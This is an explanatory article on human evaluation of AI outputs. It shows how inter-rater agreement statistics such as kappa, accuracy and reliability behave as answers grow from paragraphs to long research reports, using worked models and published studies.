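# How agreement and accuracy among human raters change as AI outputs get longer

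## What do agreement and accuracy mean when people judge a long AI answer?

In human evaluation of AI systems, people called raters judge what a language model has written. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, raters choose between pairs of outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. Outputs range from a single paragraph to a research report of many pages, and judgments of long reports may not be as reliable as judgments of paragraphs.

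Agreement is how often raters give the same verdict. Accuracy is how often a rater's verdict matches a reference label, which is a correct verdict established independently of the rater. Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose two raters read a two-page answer about a common painkiller, and both find it clear and thorough and approve it. Neither notices that, halfway down the second page, the answer gives a maximum daily dose that is twice the real one.

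Agreement and accuracy both matter when raters' verdicts are used to train a model. Disagreement adds noise, but a developer who collects enough verdicts can average much of it out. If most raters miss the same flaw in an answer, averaging doesn't correct the verdict, and training rewards the model for producing more answers like it. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), compare raters to witnesses. It is hard to know what happened when witnesses contradict each other, but witnesses who agree may still be wrong because they share a prejudice.

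### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that some matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The counts below come from a worked example in Artstein and Poesio's survey, with the labels changed so that two raters are sorting 100 AI answers.

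| | Rater A: contains an error | Rater A: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: contains an error | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: no error | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Both raters flag 20 of the 100 answers and both pass 50, so raw agreement is 0.70. Rater A flags 30% of the answers and rater B flags 40%. If each flagged at random at those rates, both would flag 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the answers and both would pass 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Because chance agreement depends on how often the raters give each verdict, kappa can fall while raw agreement rises.

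Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters by comparing every pair. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and can treat a near miss (4 against 5 on a five-point scale) as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Researchers often describe the results as "fair" or "substantial", but James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that the cut-offs for these words are conventions that not everyone accepts.

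The table doesn't show which rater is right. If all 100 answers contain an error, rater A is right 30 times and rater B 40 times. If none of them does, the raters are right 70 and 60 times. Kappa is 0.35 in both cases. Raw agreement does limit accuracy, though. When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, exactly one of them is right, so a pair who disagree on 30% of the answers must have an average accuracy between 15% and 85%. That maximum falls as agreement falls. Raters who agree on every answer could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

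### What raters have to decide

Researchers ask for verdicts of several kinds, and length bears on each of them differently.

A whole-text score is one number for the entire output, such as a rating from 1 to 5. The rater has to combine every judgment about the text into that number, and two raters may weigh a good structure against a doubtful claim differently. In a pairwise preference, the rater only chooses the better of two outputs. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020) report in *Evaluation of Text Generation* that comparing outputs has in some cases produced higher agreement than scoring them separately, but that it doesn't measure absolute quality, so the better of two answers may still be bad.

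In other tasks, raters judge errors directly. A rater can give a single verdict on whether the text contains an error, so one false number is enough for a whole report to count as having one. Or the rater can highlight each faulty stretch of text, which researchers call marking error spans. Researchers then usually measure agreement with F1, a score that runs from 0 when two raters share no marks to 1 when their marks coincide. F1 is demanding because two raters can have the same objection but highlight different words. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of human raters marked errors in summaries, and the F1 between the groups ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.34, depending on the summaries and on how overlap is counted.

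Finally, in unit-level judgements, the rater gives a separate verdict on each sentence or claim, and the researcher usually averages them. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test of this kind in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Given a source passage P and a sentence s, the rater first decides whether s is interpretable and then whether one could truthfully say "According to P, s". A yes to the second question means that the source supports the sentence, not that the sentence is true, because the source may be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the question of truth to other methods.

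A published agreement figure also depends on the level at which it was computed. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three raters marked factual errors in texts generated from data. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90 when the researchers added up the errors for each system, but 0.37 when they compared the same marks token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The raters largely agreed on which systems made more errors, but agreed much less on where the errors were. A difference between the figures for short answers and long reports may therefore have nothing to do with length if the figures were computed at different levels.

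### Where a reference label comes from

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right verdict, and one way to know it is to plant the errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two factual answers to each of 100 questions. They then put one to three false names, numbers or dates into one answer of each pair and tried to leave the style unchanged. In a published example about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other gives it eight, a difference that is hard to catch by reading for sense. When the three raters chose a side, they picked the answer without the planted errors 76.83% of the time. They called a tie in 18% of cases. If ties count as failures, which seems fair when one answer is known to be worse, accuracy drops to about 63%.

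A second source is questions with known answers. A mathematics problem has a solution and a programming task has tests that the code must pass, so researchers can check a rater's verdict on a long worked answer against the solution or the test results. The known answers can themselves be wrong. Findeis and colleagues compared their 116 school mathematics problems with publicly reported errors and found two wrong answers in the official key, then solved the remaining problems by hand and found no more. A correct final result also does not guarantee that every statement leading to it is correct.

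Where neither method applies, researchers use expert adjudication, in which specialists examine the evidence and settle on a label. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such labels are. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid among them 143 claims whose status the researchers already knew. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of these right. They would have scored about 84% by rejecting every claim, because the researchers had constructed 120 of the 143 to be false. The 60.8% figure also leaves the error detection rate (the share of the errors present that a rater finds) uncertain. It represents 87 correct verdicts, so the experts could have caught anywhere from 53% to 73% of the false claims, depending on how many of the true ones they got right.

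Accuracy rose to 90.9% after three further rounds in which the experts reviewed verdicts and evidence from automated fact-checkers. So adjudication can produce good labels, but a specialist working alone apparently can't produce them in a single pass.

Long open-ended reports rarely come with reference labels because checking them takes so long. Huang and colleagues note that checking one claim can take hours, and one report may contain hundreds of claims. Their 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours of expert time. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) observe in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* that an open-ended research question has no single correct report as its answer. Raters can establish that a claim in a report is false, but which of two reports is better may depend on what the reader wanted. James similarly notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity rather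 than careless work.

As a result, research on long outputs relies on agreement, often as a substitute for correctness, and even agreement data are scarce. Celikyilmaz and colleagues cite a review of 135 papers on text generation, only 18% of which reported any agreement analysis. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, scored 1,440 pairs of reports automatically and had human preferences for 80.

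### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

Output length is the length of the text being judged. Source length is the length of whatever the rater must consult to judge it. A summary of a novel may be 200 words long while its source has 100,000, and a rater who struggles to judge the summary does so because of the novel. The source can also be short. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence claim about the total running time of a film trilogy, which a rater can check by adding three numbers from a single sentence. In research reports, both lengths tend to grow together because a longer report draws on more literature, so it is hard to tell which one makes judging difficult.

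When researchers say that a judge has a "length bias", they usually mean that the judge favours the longer of two answers. Findeis and colleagues mention this as a known fault of automated judges. The bias concerns the difference in length between the two answers, not their overall length. A pair of 100 and 300 words has the same difference as a pair of 3,000 and 3,200 words, but the second pair takes far more reading. A finding about length bias therefore does not show how accuracy changes when both answers get longer.

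For output length itself, three rough sizes are useful to keep in mind:

- **About 100 words.** This is a paragraph, a short reply or a news summary. Most of the answers in the planted-error experiment of Findeis and colleagues were five sentences long and so only a little above this size.
- **200 to 350 words.** This is a full chatbot answer of several paragraphs. The Pisa answer with nine storeys has eight sentences and about 210 words.
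- **Several thousand words.** This is the size of a report from a "deep research" system, which searches the web or the scientific literature and writes up what it finds. Hwang and colleagues' expert raters took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three such reports, or about a quarter of an hour each. Set against the hours that one difficult claim can take, that is time to read a report but not to check it.

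### What might happen as the text grows

Accuracy may fall gradually as answers get longer, because each extra paragraph gives raters more to check and leaves less attention for it. It may instead collapse if raters check properly up to some limit of time or patience and then skim. In that case, accuracy would hold up over a range of lengths and then drop steeply. An experiment with only two lengths cannot distinguish a gradual fall from a collapse, because both can produce the same accuracy at those two lengths.

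Accuracy may also fall without lowering agreement. Raters who cannot check the content may rely on surface cues such as length, formatting, fluency or a confident tone. Since every rater sees the same cues, agreement could hold steady or even rise. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a rater facing many factual statements can easily miss the one false one and judge by writing style instead. James reports that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. Neither source shows that this happens more in longer texts.

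A competing view is that length matters less than how close the outputs are in quality, who is judging and what they have to decide. For example, suppose real differences between outputs contribute four units of variance to a set of scores and rater noise contributes one. The intraclass correlation is then 4/5, or 0.80. If the outputs become more alike, so that their differences contribute only one unit, the correlation falls to 0.50 even though the raters are just as careful. The gap between 0.90 and 0.37 for one set of error marks also arose with no change in the text. Among the report benchmarks tabulated by Hwang and colleagues, expert agreement ranges from 55% to 84% where it is given as a percentage, but the benchmarks differ in their questions, systems and raters, so no single cause can be identified for the spread. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to lengthen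 the outputs while keeping the quality gap, the raters and the question the same.

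## What would a longer text do to the numbers even if raters stayed equally careful?

Even if raters were equally careful with short and long texts, the figures for the two would differ. A longer text has more claims that can be wrong, and it gives raters more chances to notice an error or to see one that isn't there. Most of the usual statistics change for that reason alone, though some rise and others fall. A simple model can be used to calculate the size of these changes.

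### A text as a list of claims

Suppose a text has n claims, and each is wrong with probability p. A rater flags a wrong claim with probability d (the error detection rate) and a correct claim with probability f (the false alarm rate). All of these events are independent. "Equally careful" means that d and f don't change with the length of the text. The rater gives the whole text a single verdict, and says it contains an error if they flagged at least one claim.

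The text is free of errors only if all n claims are correct, so

chance that the text contains an error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A rater flags any given claim with probability q = pd + (1 − p)f and passes the text only if they flag nothing, so

chance that a rater flags the text = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Two raters both leave a given claim unflagged with probability s = p(1 − d)^2 + (1 − p)(1 − f)^2. They therefore both pass the text with probability s^n, and they disagree when exactly one of them passes it. That gives

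raw agreement = 1 − 2[(1 − q)^n − s^n]

Chance agreement is (1 − q)^(2n) + [1 − (1 − q)^n]^2, and kappa follows from the two agreement figures as before. The verdict is correct when the text has an error and the rater flags it, or when neither is the case:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)^n − (1 − q)^n + 2[(1 − p)(1 − f)]^n

Finally, the rater misses no error at all with probability [1 − p(1 − d)]^n.

Suppose 5% of claims are wrong, and raters catch 60% of the wrong claims and flag 1% of the correct ones. These values are illustrative, not measured. Then q is 0.0395 and s is about 0.939. At one or two claims per sentence, 5 claims make a short paragraph, 20 a full chatbot answer and 80 a few pages.

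| | 5 claims | 20 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains an error | 23% | 64% | 98% |
| A rater flags the text | 18% | 55% | 96% |
| Two raters agree (raw agreement) | 83% | 68% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| The verdict is correct (accuracy) | 88% | 78% | 96% |
| The rater misses no error | 90% | 67% | 20% |

The rater is the same in every column. A researcher who compared 20 claims with 80 would conclude that raters do better on long texts if the measure was accuracy, but that they fail on long texts if the measure was how often they caught every error. Both figures would be correct. Raw agreement and accuracy are both lowest at around 20 claims, so whether a study found a fall or a rise could also depend on which two lengths it compared.

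The 96% accuracy at 80 claims is lower than the 98% that someone would get by saying "contains an error" about every text without reading any of them. Two people who did this would also agree on every text. False alarms become more likely as texts get longer. A rater who wrongly flags 1% of correct claims will flag an error-free text of 80 claims 55% of the time. The texts that a rater passes are also more likely to contain an error as length increases. Of these texts, 10% contain an error at 5 claims, 34% at 20 and 81% at 80.

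Two raters can also agree on the verdict without having seen the same problem. In 16% of the 80-claim texts, both raters flag the text but have no flagged claim in common, compared with less than 1% of the 5-claim texts.

If the researcher scores each claim separately, length has no effect. The raters catch 60% of errors at every length, and kappa computed over individual claims is always 0.44.

### Why kappa falls when almost every text has an error

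Kappa at 80 claims is less than a third of its value at 5 claims, even though raw agreement is higher. The main reason is that kappa depends on how common errors are. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives a formula for the simple case in which a verdict is equally likely to be correct whether or not the text has an error. Let P be the share of texts that contain an error and c the chance that a verdict is correct. Then

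kappa = P(1 − P) / [c(1 − c)/(2c − 1)^2 + P(1 − P)]

Raters who are right 90% of the time have a raw agreement of 82%, whatever share of the texts contains an error. Their kappa is highest, at 0.64, when half of the texts contain an error. It drops to 0.25 when 95% do and 0.12 when 98% do, and it falls towards zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing with real data. Two veterinary specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), both saying "yes" to 52 and "no" to one, and kappa was 0.18. The researchers then altered the data so that the 53 agreements split into 27 and 26, and left the seven disagreements as they were. Kappa rose to 0.77.

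Kappa can even turn negative. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 paper on extracting legal reasoning, reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores on the form of summaries. The paired scores were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but almost all of them fell into one category.

In the many-claims model, kappa also falls because each added claim gives one rater another chance to raise a false alarm or to miss the only error that the other rater caught. Between 5 and 20 claims, kappa drops from 0.42 to 0.34, even though the share of texts with an error moves closer to one half, which should raise kappa. False alarms cause much of the decline. If raters never flagged a correct claim, kappa at 80 claims would be 0.31 instead of 0.13.

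Statisticians disagree about whether this behaviour is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) sets out both positions. Gwet objects that kappa calculates chance agreement as if raters had assigned every rating at random, which nobody believes. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve, by any measure, when the things being rated are nearly all alike. Their reply seems right for long texts. If 98% of reports contain an error, asking whether a report contains one barely distinguishes it from the others. A low kappa fairly reflects this, but it is a poor measure of how carefully the raters read.

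One proposed remedy is a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, which for two raters and a yes-or-no verdict is twice the raw agreement minus 1. In the worked example it would be 0.65, 0.35 and 0.87, so it falls and rises with raw agreement. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024), in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, note the criticism that such a measure does not adjust for chance.

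Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is more informative. When one rater in the model flags a text, the other also flags it 52% of the time at 5 claims, 71% at 20 and 97% at 80. When one rater passes a text, the other also passes it 89% of the time at 5 claims, 64% at 20 and 16% at 80. Kowalska and colleagues found a similar split in their original data, with 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

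Counting errors also helps, because a count can keep rising after the yes-or-no verdict has reached its ceiling. In *From Judgments to Issues*, a measure based on well-spread counts had a kappa of 0.91. In the many-claims model, the correlation between two raters' error counts is 0.44 at every length.

These results also mean that a kappa measured on paragraphs cannot be applied to reports. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988) recommends testing reliability in a population where the characteristic is about as common as it will be in actual use. A report is much more likely than a paragraph to contain at least one error. The professional translators in Castilho's *On the Same Page?* (2020), for example, nearly always agreed that a document contained an error.

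### Averaging many verdicts

When a researcher averages unit-level judgements into one score for the text, however, a longer text makes that score more reliable, for the same reason that an exam with 80 questions measures a student better than an exam with 5.

Let r be the reliability of a single verdict, expressed as an intraclass correlation. If r is 0.1, then 10% of the variation in unit verdicts reflects which text the unit came from, and the other 90% reflects the particular unit and the rater's own noise. Averaging n verdicts leaves the first part as it is and divides the second by n. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n), or in general

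reliability of the average = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. With r = 0.1, it gives a reliability of 0.36 for 5 units, 0.69 for 20 and 0.90 for 80. So the rater whose yes-or-no verdicts have a kappa of 0.13 on long texts could produce highly reliable average scores for the same texts.

How much reliability the average gains depends on how much the texts' true error rates differ. Suppose that error rates vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around the average of 5%. If the raters in the worked example judged separate samples of claims, their r would be only about 0.02, and the reliabilities would be roughly 0.11, 0.32 and 0.65. If two raters judged the same claims, the correlation between their averages would be higher, at 0.48, 0.61 and 0.80, because both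 averages would also reflect which claims happened to be wrong.

The formula can apply even though a report's claims aren't interchangeable, since a date is easier to check than a conclusion about causes. Textbooks usually require the units to be parallel, which roughly means interchangeable, but Ellis and Sijtsma prove in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* that it is enough for the units to be a random sample from a large pool and for the errors in the verdicts to be unrelated. In their simulations, the formula still predicted too much improvement when short tests measured several different things at once. They also point out that if the things being rated don't truly differ, adding units doesn't help and reliability goes to zero.

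Unrelated errors are probably the harder condition to meet when people read a long text. A rater who liked the introduction may be lenient for the next ten pages. Suppose the rater's general impression of the text accounts for 10 of the 90 percentage points of variation that are noise. That part is the same in every verdict, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The reliabilities become 0.28, 0.42 and 0.48, and they can't rise above 0.50 however long the text is.

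The formula also assumes that the rater judges all n units. If a rater has time to read only the first 20 of 80 claims, the average has the reliability of 20 verdicts, and only if those claims are typical of the rest.

Pairwise preferences can become more or less accurate as texts get longer, depending on whether the difference in the number of errors grows too. Suppose a rater prefers whichever text has fewer flagged claims. If one text has an error rate of 3% and the other 7%, the worse text gets on average 0.12 more flags at 5 claims and 1.9 more at 80. The random variation in that difference grows more slowly, from a standard deviation of about 0.6 flags to about 2.5, so the rater picks the better text more often as the texts get longer. But if the two texts are equally good except for a single planted error, the worse one gets on average only 0.59 more flags at any length, so the growing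 variation makes the rater pick the better text less often. Experiments with a fixed number of planted errors, such as that of Findeis and colleagues, would thus show accuracy falling with length even if raters checked every claim equally well.

### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The many-claims model assumes that errors are independent and raters are identical, but neither assumption is likely to be true. The table below shows the results of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the average values of p, d and f the same. Each cell gives the results for 5, 20 and 80 claims.

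| | Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83%, 68%, 93% | 0.42, 0.34, 0.13 | 88%, 78%, 96% |
| All errors fall in one text out of five | 87%, 75%, 60% | 0.49, 0.44, 0.14 | 92%, 85%, 56% |
| Every rater misses the same errors | 92%, 84%, 96% | 0.74, 0.68, 0.43 | 88%, 78%, 96% |
| One strict and one lenient rater | 80%, 58%, 80% | 0.36, 0.26, 0.04 | 88%, 76%, 90% (average) |

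**Errors cluster.** A system that misunderstands a topic may get many claims wrong in one answer and none in the next. In the second row, a fifth of the texts have an error rate of 25% and the others have no errors. Most long texts are then free of errors, so raw agreement and accuracy keep falling with length instead of recovering. At 80 claims, accuracy is 56% because raters mistakenly flag more than half of the error-free texts, but the chance of missing no error is 80% instead of 20%. The recovery in the original figures depends heavily on errors being spread evenly across texts, so its absence doesn't show that raters became careless.

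**Some errors are hard for everyone.** All raters may miss a false claim in a specialist field but notice an impossible date. The third row shows the extreme case, in which all raters catch the same 60% of errors and miss the other 40%. Agreement and kappa rise a great deal, but accuracy doesn't change. Two raters now both miss an error 40% of the time, compared with 16% if they were independent. According to Tian and colleagues, earlier simulations of agreement statistics all treated raters as independent, although people who rate the same subjects tend to make correlated decisions. Shared surface cues would also raise agreement.

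Longer answers may contain more errors per claim as well as more claims. If 10% of the claims in a 20-claim text are wrong instead of 5%, raw agreement rises from 68% to 75% and accuracy from 78% to 84%. Kappa barely moves, from 0.34 to 0.33. The chance that a rater misses no errors drops from 67% to 44%. Making the text longer has much the same effects, except that kappa changes more. Fewer errors per claim would have the opposite effects. A study of length therefore needs to count the errors in its short and long texts.

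**Raters differ in strictness.** In the last row, the strict rater catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, while the lenient one catches 40% of errors and never flags a correct claim. They flag 5.9% and 2% of individual claims, but 70% and 33% of texts with 20 claims. Both raw agreement and kappa fall with each increase in length. Kowalska and colleagues describe a useful check, the highest kappa two raters could reach given how often each says yes. For this pair at 20 claims, it is 0.35. Low agreement on longer texts can therefore reflect different thresholds rather than reduced attention.

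### The baseline for constant care

The last table lists what should happen to each statistic as texts get longer if raters stay equally careful, error density stays constant, errors are spread evenly and raters have similar standards. A change in a real study suggests that raters are doing better or worse only if it departs from this pattern.

| Statistic | Expected change as the text grows |
|---|---|
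| Error detection rate | None |
| Raw agreement and kappa on individual claims | None |
| Raw agreement on "contains an error" | Falls, then rises |
| Kappa on "contains an error" | Falls |
| Accuracy of "contains an error" | Falls, then rises |
| Chance that a rater misses no error | Falls |
| Reliability of averaged unit verdicts | Rises if the texts differ in quality |
| Accuracy of pairwise preference, different error rates | Rises |
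| Accuracy of pairwise preference, one planted error | Falls |

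## How well do raters agree on paragraph-length answers to open questions?

Long-form question answering means answering an open question, such as why almost all boats are white, in a paragraph or more. Researchers often take the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations and other users vote the answers up or down. In the early studies, answers averaged roughly 100 to 300 words.

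Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, asked volunteers to choose the better of two paragraph-length answers and then interviewed them. The volunteers said they often didn't know the topic, since most were computer science graduate students and the questions ranged from history to biology. They also found answers of this length hard to judge. Comparing a pair took about two minutes on average and was especially hard when part of an answer was correct and the rest contradicted or repeated it. A model's answer and a human one often both seemed fluent and similar in style until one drifted off-topic, so a rater who stopped reading early could miss the difference.

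Raters said in interviews that they found length tiring, but the interviews don't show that it made them disagree. Krishna and colleagues collected only one verdict per pair, so their data contain no measure of agreement. Raters called a tie in 27% to 32% of verdicts when both answers came from nearly identical versions of one system, but in only 11% to 18% when one answer was the longest that a Reddit user had written. The pairs with more text produced fewer ties, presumably because their answers differed more in quality.

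### Experts in seven fields

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields. Each expert judged 20 pairs of answers in their own field, for a total of 260 judgements on 140 pairs. Of these pairs, 75 contained a popular human answer and one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The other 65 contained a popular human answer and a less popular human answer. The experts had to choose one answer from each pair and write a paragraph explaining why.

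They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, roughly ten times as long as Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, although the answers were shorter (about 100 words on average, compared with 180 to 300). For answers of this length, the time a judgement takes seems to depend more on the rater's task than on the length of the text.

Two experts agreed 80% of the time. For comparison, Xu and colleagues cite 73% agreement among the raters of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web and wrote answers of about 140 words. Those raters were crowdworkers, hired online for small paid tasks, and judged different questions from the experts.

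Chemistry, law and computing had only one expert each, so agreement figures exist for four fields. The average lengths below combine the human and model answers.

| Field | Experts | Average answer length | Unanimous verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 78 words | 13 of 20 | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 85 words | 15 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Economics | 2 | 94 words | 14 of 20 | 0.40 |
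| History | 3 | 131 words | 15 of 20 | 0.65 |

The table's counts of unanimous verdicts are inferred from an appendix, in which Xu and colleagues tested a language model on the pairs where all experts agreed, after setting two aside as examples. Adding those two back gives the counts, which fit the published kappas. History and physics have the same count, but history has a higher kappa because it had three experts and physics had two, and three people are less likely to all agree by chance.

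History has the highest kappa of any field even though its human answers were the longest on average, so longer answers don't always mean less agreement. Xu and colleagues give an average of 356 words for the 15 human history answers that competed with GPT-3, but their appendix gives 158 words for all 25. Those figures can't both be right, because the 15 answers alone would bring the overall average above 210. The median was only 68 words, so a few very long answers account for much of the average.

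This result is only weak evidence against a simple rule. With 20 pairs per field, the gap of 0.25 between history and economics is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. One more unanimous verdict in economics would have brought its kappa level with that of physics. Without history, the trend reverses and kappa falls as length rises, although a difference of 16 words can hardly explain that.

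The fields also differed in ways other than length. The model's history answers averaged 85 words, so many of the human answers they were compared with were probably much longer, and the experts preferred the human answer about 76% of the time. Choosing between a detailed answer and a sparse one may be easy even if the detailed one takes longer to read. The history questions were also longer than those in other fields, and different people judged them. All four averages are paragraph-length, so the comparison couldn't show what happens at 1,000 words.

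### Why raters prefer different answers

Xu and colleagues think experts can disagree without either being at fault. Two physicists in their study compared explanations of how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once. One answer used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. The first physicist rejected it because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal, and the second preferred it because the analogy made the idea easier to understand. Both had noticed the same sentence, so more careful reading would not have made them agree.

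The researchers also compared 50 written justifications from their experts with 50 from the WebGPT crowdworkers. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason in 12 justifications and crowdworkers in 6. Crowdworkers were far more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which a person can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups cited ease of understanding equally often, and it was the most common deciding reason for each.

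Experts and crowdworkers judged different questions, and crowdworkers had source documents to check the answers against. The experts' justifications were also almost four times as long, which gave them more room to mention any given quality. Longer justifications can't explain why crowdworkers cited conciseness more often, so the difference in priorities is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

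These priorities could make length a source of disagreement. A longer answer tends to be more complete and less concise, so a rater who values completeness and one who values brevity will disagree more as the difference in length grows. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted 100 disagreements from each of two preference datasets by cause, provides some evidence for this. Raters as a group are known to prefer longer responses, but individuals often differed over how much detail they wanted and whether they wanted paragraphs, lists or headings. A large gap in length may therefore make agreement easier when one answer is plainly too thin, and harder when both are adequate and the choice is a matter of taste.

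### The effect of a reference text and a tie option

Studies of long-form answers also differ in the materials they give raters. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) supplied a reference answer with each question. Raters picked out the key information in the reference, checked which of the two responses contained it, and then chose the better response or called a tie. Each comparison took about seven minutes, and Cohen's kappa between the two raters was about 0.65.

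That equals the highest figure in Xu and colleagues' study, although agreement should have been harder to reach. The English responses were more than twice as long, at roughly 245 words, and Fan and colleagues chose pairs that were hard to tell apart, such as human answers with similar numbers of votes and answers from models of similar rank.

The reference probably helped raters agree, but it wasn't the only difference. Raters could start work only after they had reached 90% consistency on 35 practice records, so the study selected people who would agree. They were also judging which response covered more of the reference, and two raters can agree on that without agreeing on which response is better for a reader. For the English questions, the reference was a top-ranked Reddit answer that experts had reviewed, and any error they missed could lead both raters to the same wrong verdict.

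Agreement can also be very low on very short answers. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024), pairs of doctors compared answers to 400 health questions from the public. Despite the title, the models were told to use at most three sentences. For each of six criteria, including correctness and helpfulness, the doctors could choose either answer, "tie" (equally good) or "neither" (equally bad). On correctness, the two doctors agreed on 36% to 49% of answer pairs, depending on the batch of 100. Kappas calculated from these rates and the published figures for chance agreement range from 0.07 to 0.27.

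| | Length of the answers | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | Three sentences at most | Four options, no reference | Kappa 0.07 to 0.27 on correctness |
| Xu and colleagues | About 100 words | Two options, no reference | Kappa 0.40 to 0.65, depending on the field |
| Fan and colleagues | Roughly 245 words (English part) | Three options, with a reference | Kappa about 0.65 |

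Agreement rises with length in this table, but the studies used different raters, questions and options, so we can't conclude that longer answers make people agree more. Comparing paragraphs from one study with reports from another has the same weakness, even when agreement falls with length, as most people would expect.

A tie option can raise or lower measured agreement even when raters read the same texts with the same care. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, both raters see that one answer is clearly better (the first in half of them, the second in the other half). The other 40 pairs are too close to call. If the raters must choose, they pick at random on the close pairs and agree on half of them, so raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60. If ties are allowed and both raters call one on every close pair, they agree on all 100 pairs and kappa is 1. If only one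 rater calls ties, they disagree on all 40 close pairs, so raw agreement is 60% and kappa is 0.43. Kappa varies more across these three cases than across Xu and colleagues' four fields.

Across the six criteria and four batches, the doctors gave different verdicts 1,239 times out of 2,400. In 991 of those cases (80%), one doctor chose an answer and the other said "tie" or "neither". They chose opposite answers only 138 times. If only opposite choices counted as disagreement, the doctors would have agreed 94% of the time instead of 48%. That count is very generous, but it shows that the doctors mostly disagreed about whether the difference between the answers was large enough to matter, and rarely about which answer was better.

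In the last two batches, the most common mismatch by far was between "response A" and a tie, with 405 cases, compared with 56 for "response B" and a tie. One doctor may have needed a bigger difference before preferring one response. Hwang and colleagues also name the handling of ties as one reason for the relatively low agreement in their study of research reports. They found substantially higher agreement when they kept only three systems of clearly different quality.

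Prevalence affects some of these figures too. In three of the four batches, the doctors agreed on 95% of the verdicts about bias, but kappa was zero because nearly all the verdicts were the same. In *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, Fleiss' kappa for the quality of long answers is also low for the same reason.

Even a single rater may be inconsistent about close pairs. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice for 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first called one response only slightly better, and for 34 of the other 46. So some of the disagreement between two raters probably comes from each rater's own indecision, and would remain even if they had the same priorities.

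### Agreement by length in larger datasets

The best way to separate the effect of length from these other influences would be to group the answers in one large dataset by length and compute agreement within each group. No 2025 or 2026 study of long-form answers appears to have published such figures for human raters, either by answer length or by the difference in length between two answers.

Even a large dataset can't show how well raters agree if each pair of answers has only one verdict. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, assembled 1.3 million preferences between long-form answers, most of them from a dataset that infers preferences from votes on Reddit and the question site Stack Exchange. That dataset counts a later comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. The score combines many people's votes, but each pair gets only one label, so there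 are no separate verdicts to compare. Votes are also a rough guide to quality, since Xu and colleagues' experts preferred the more popular of two human answers only 62% of the time.

Some datasets have several verdicts per pair, but they can overstate how much raters agree. According to *Diverging Preferences*, the original release of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, left out samples on which raters disagreed strongly. If raters disagree more often at some lengths than at others, such filtering would hide part of the difference.

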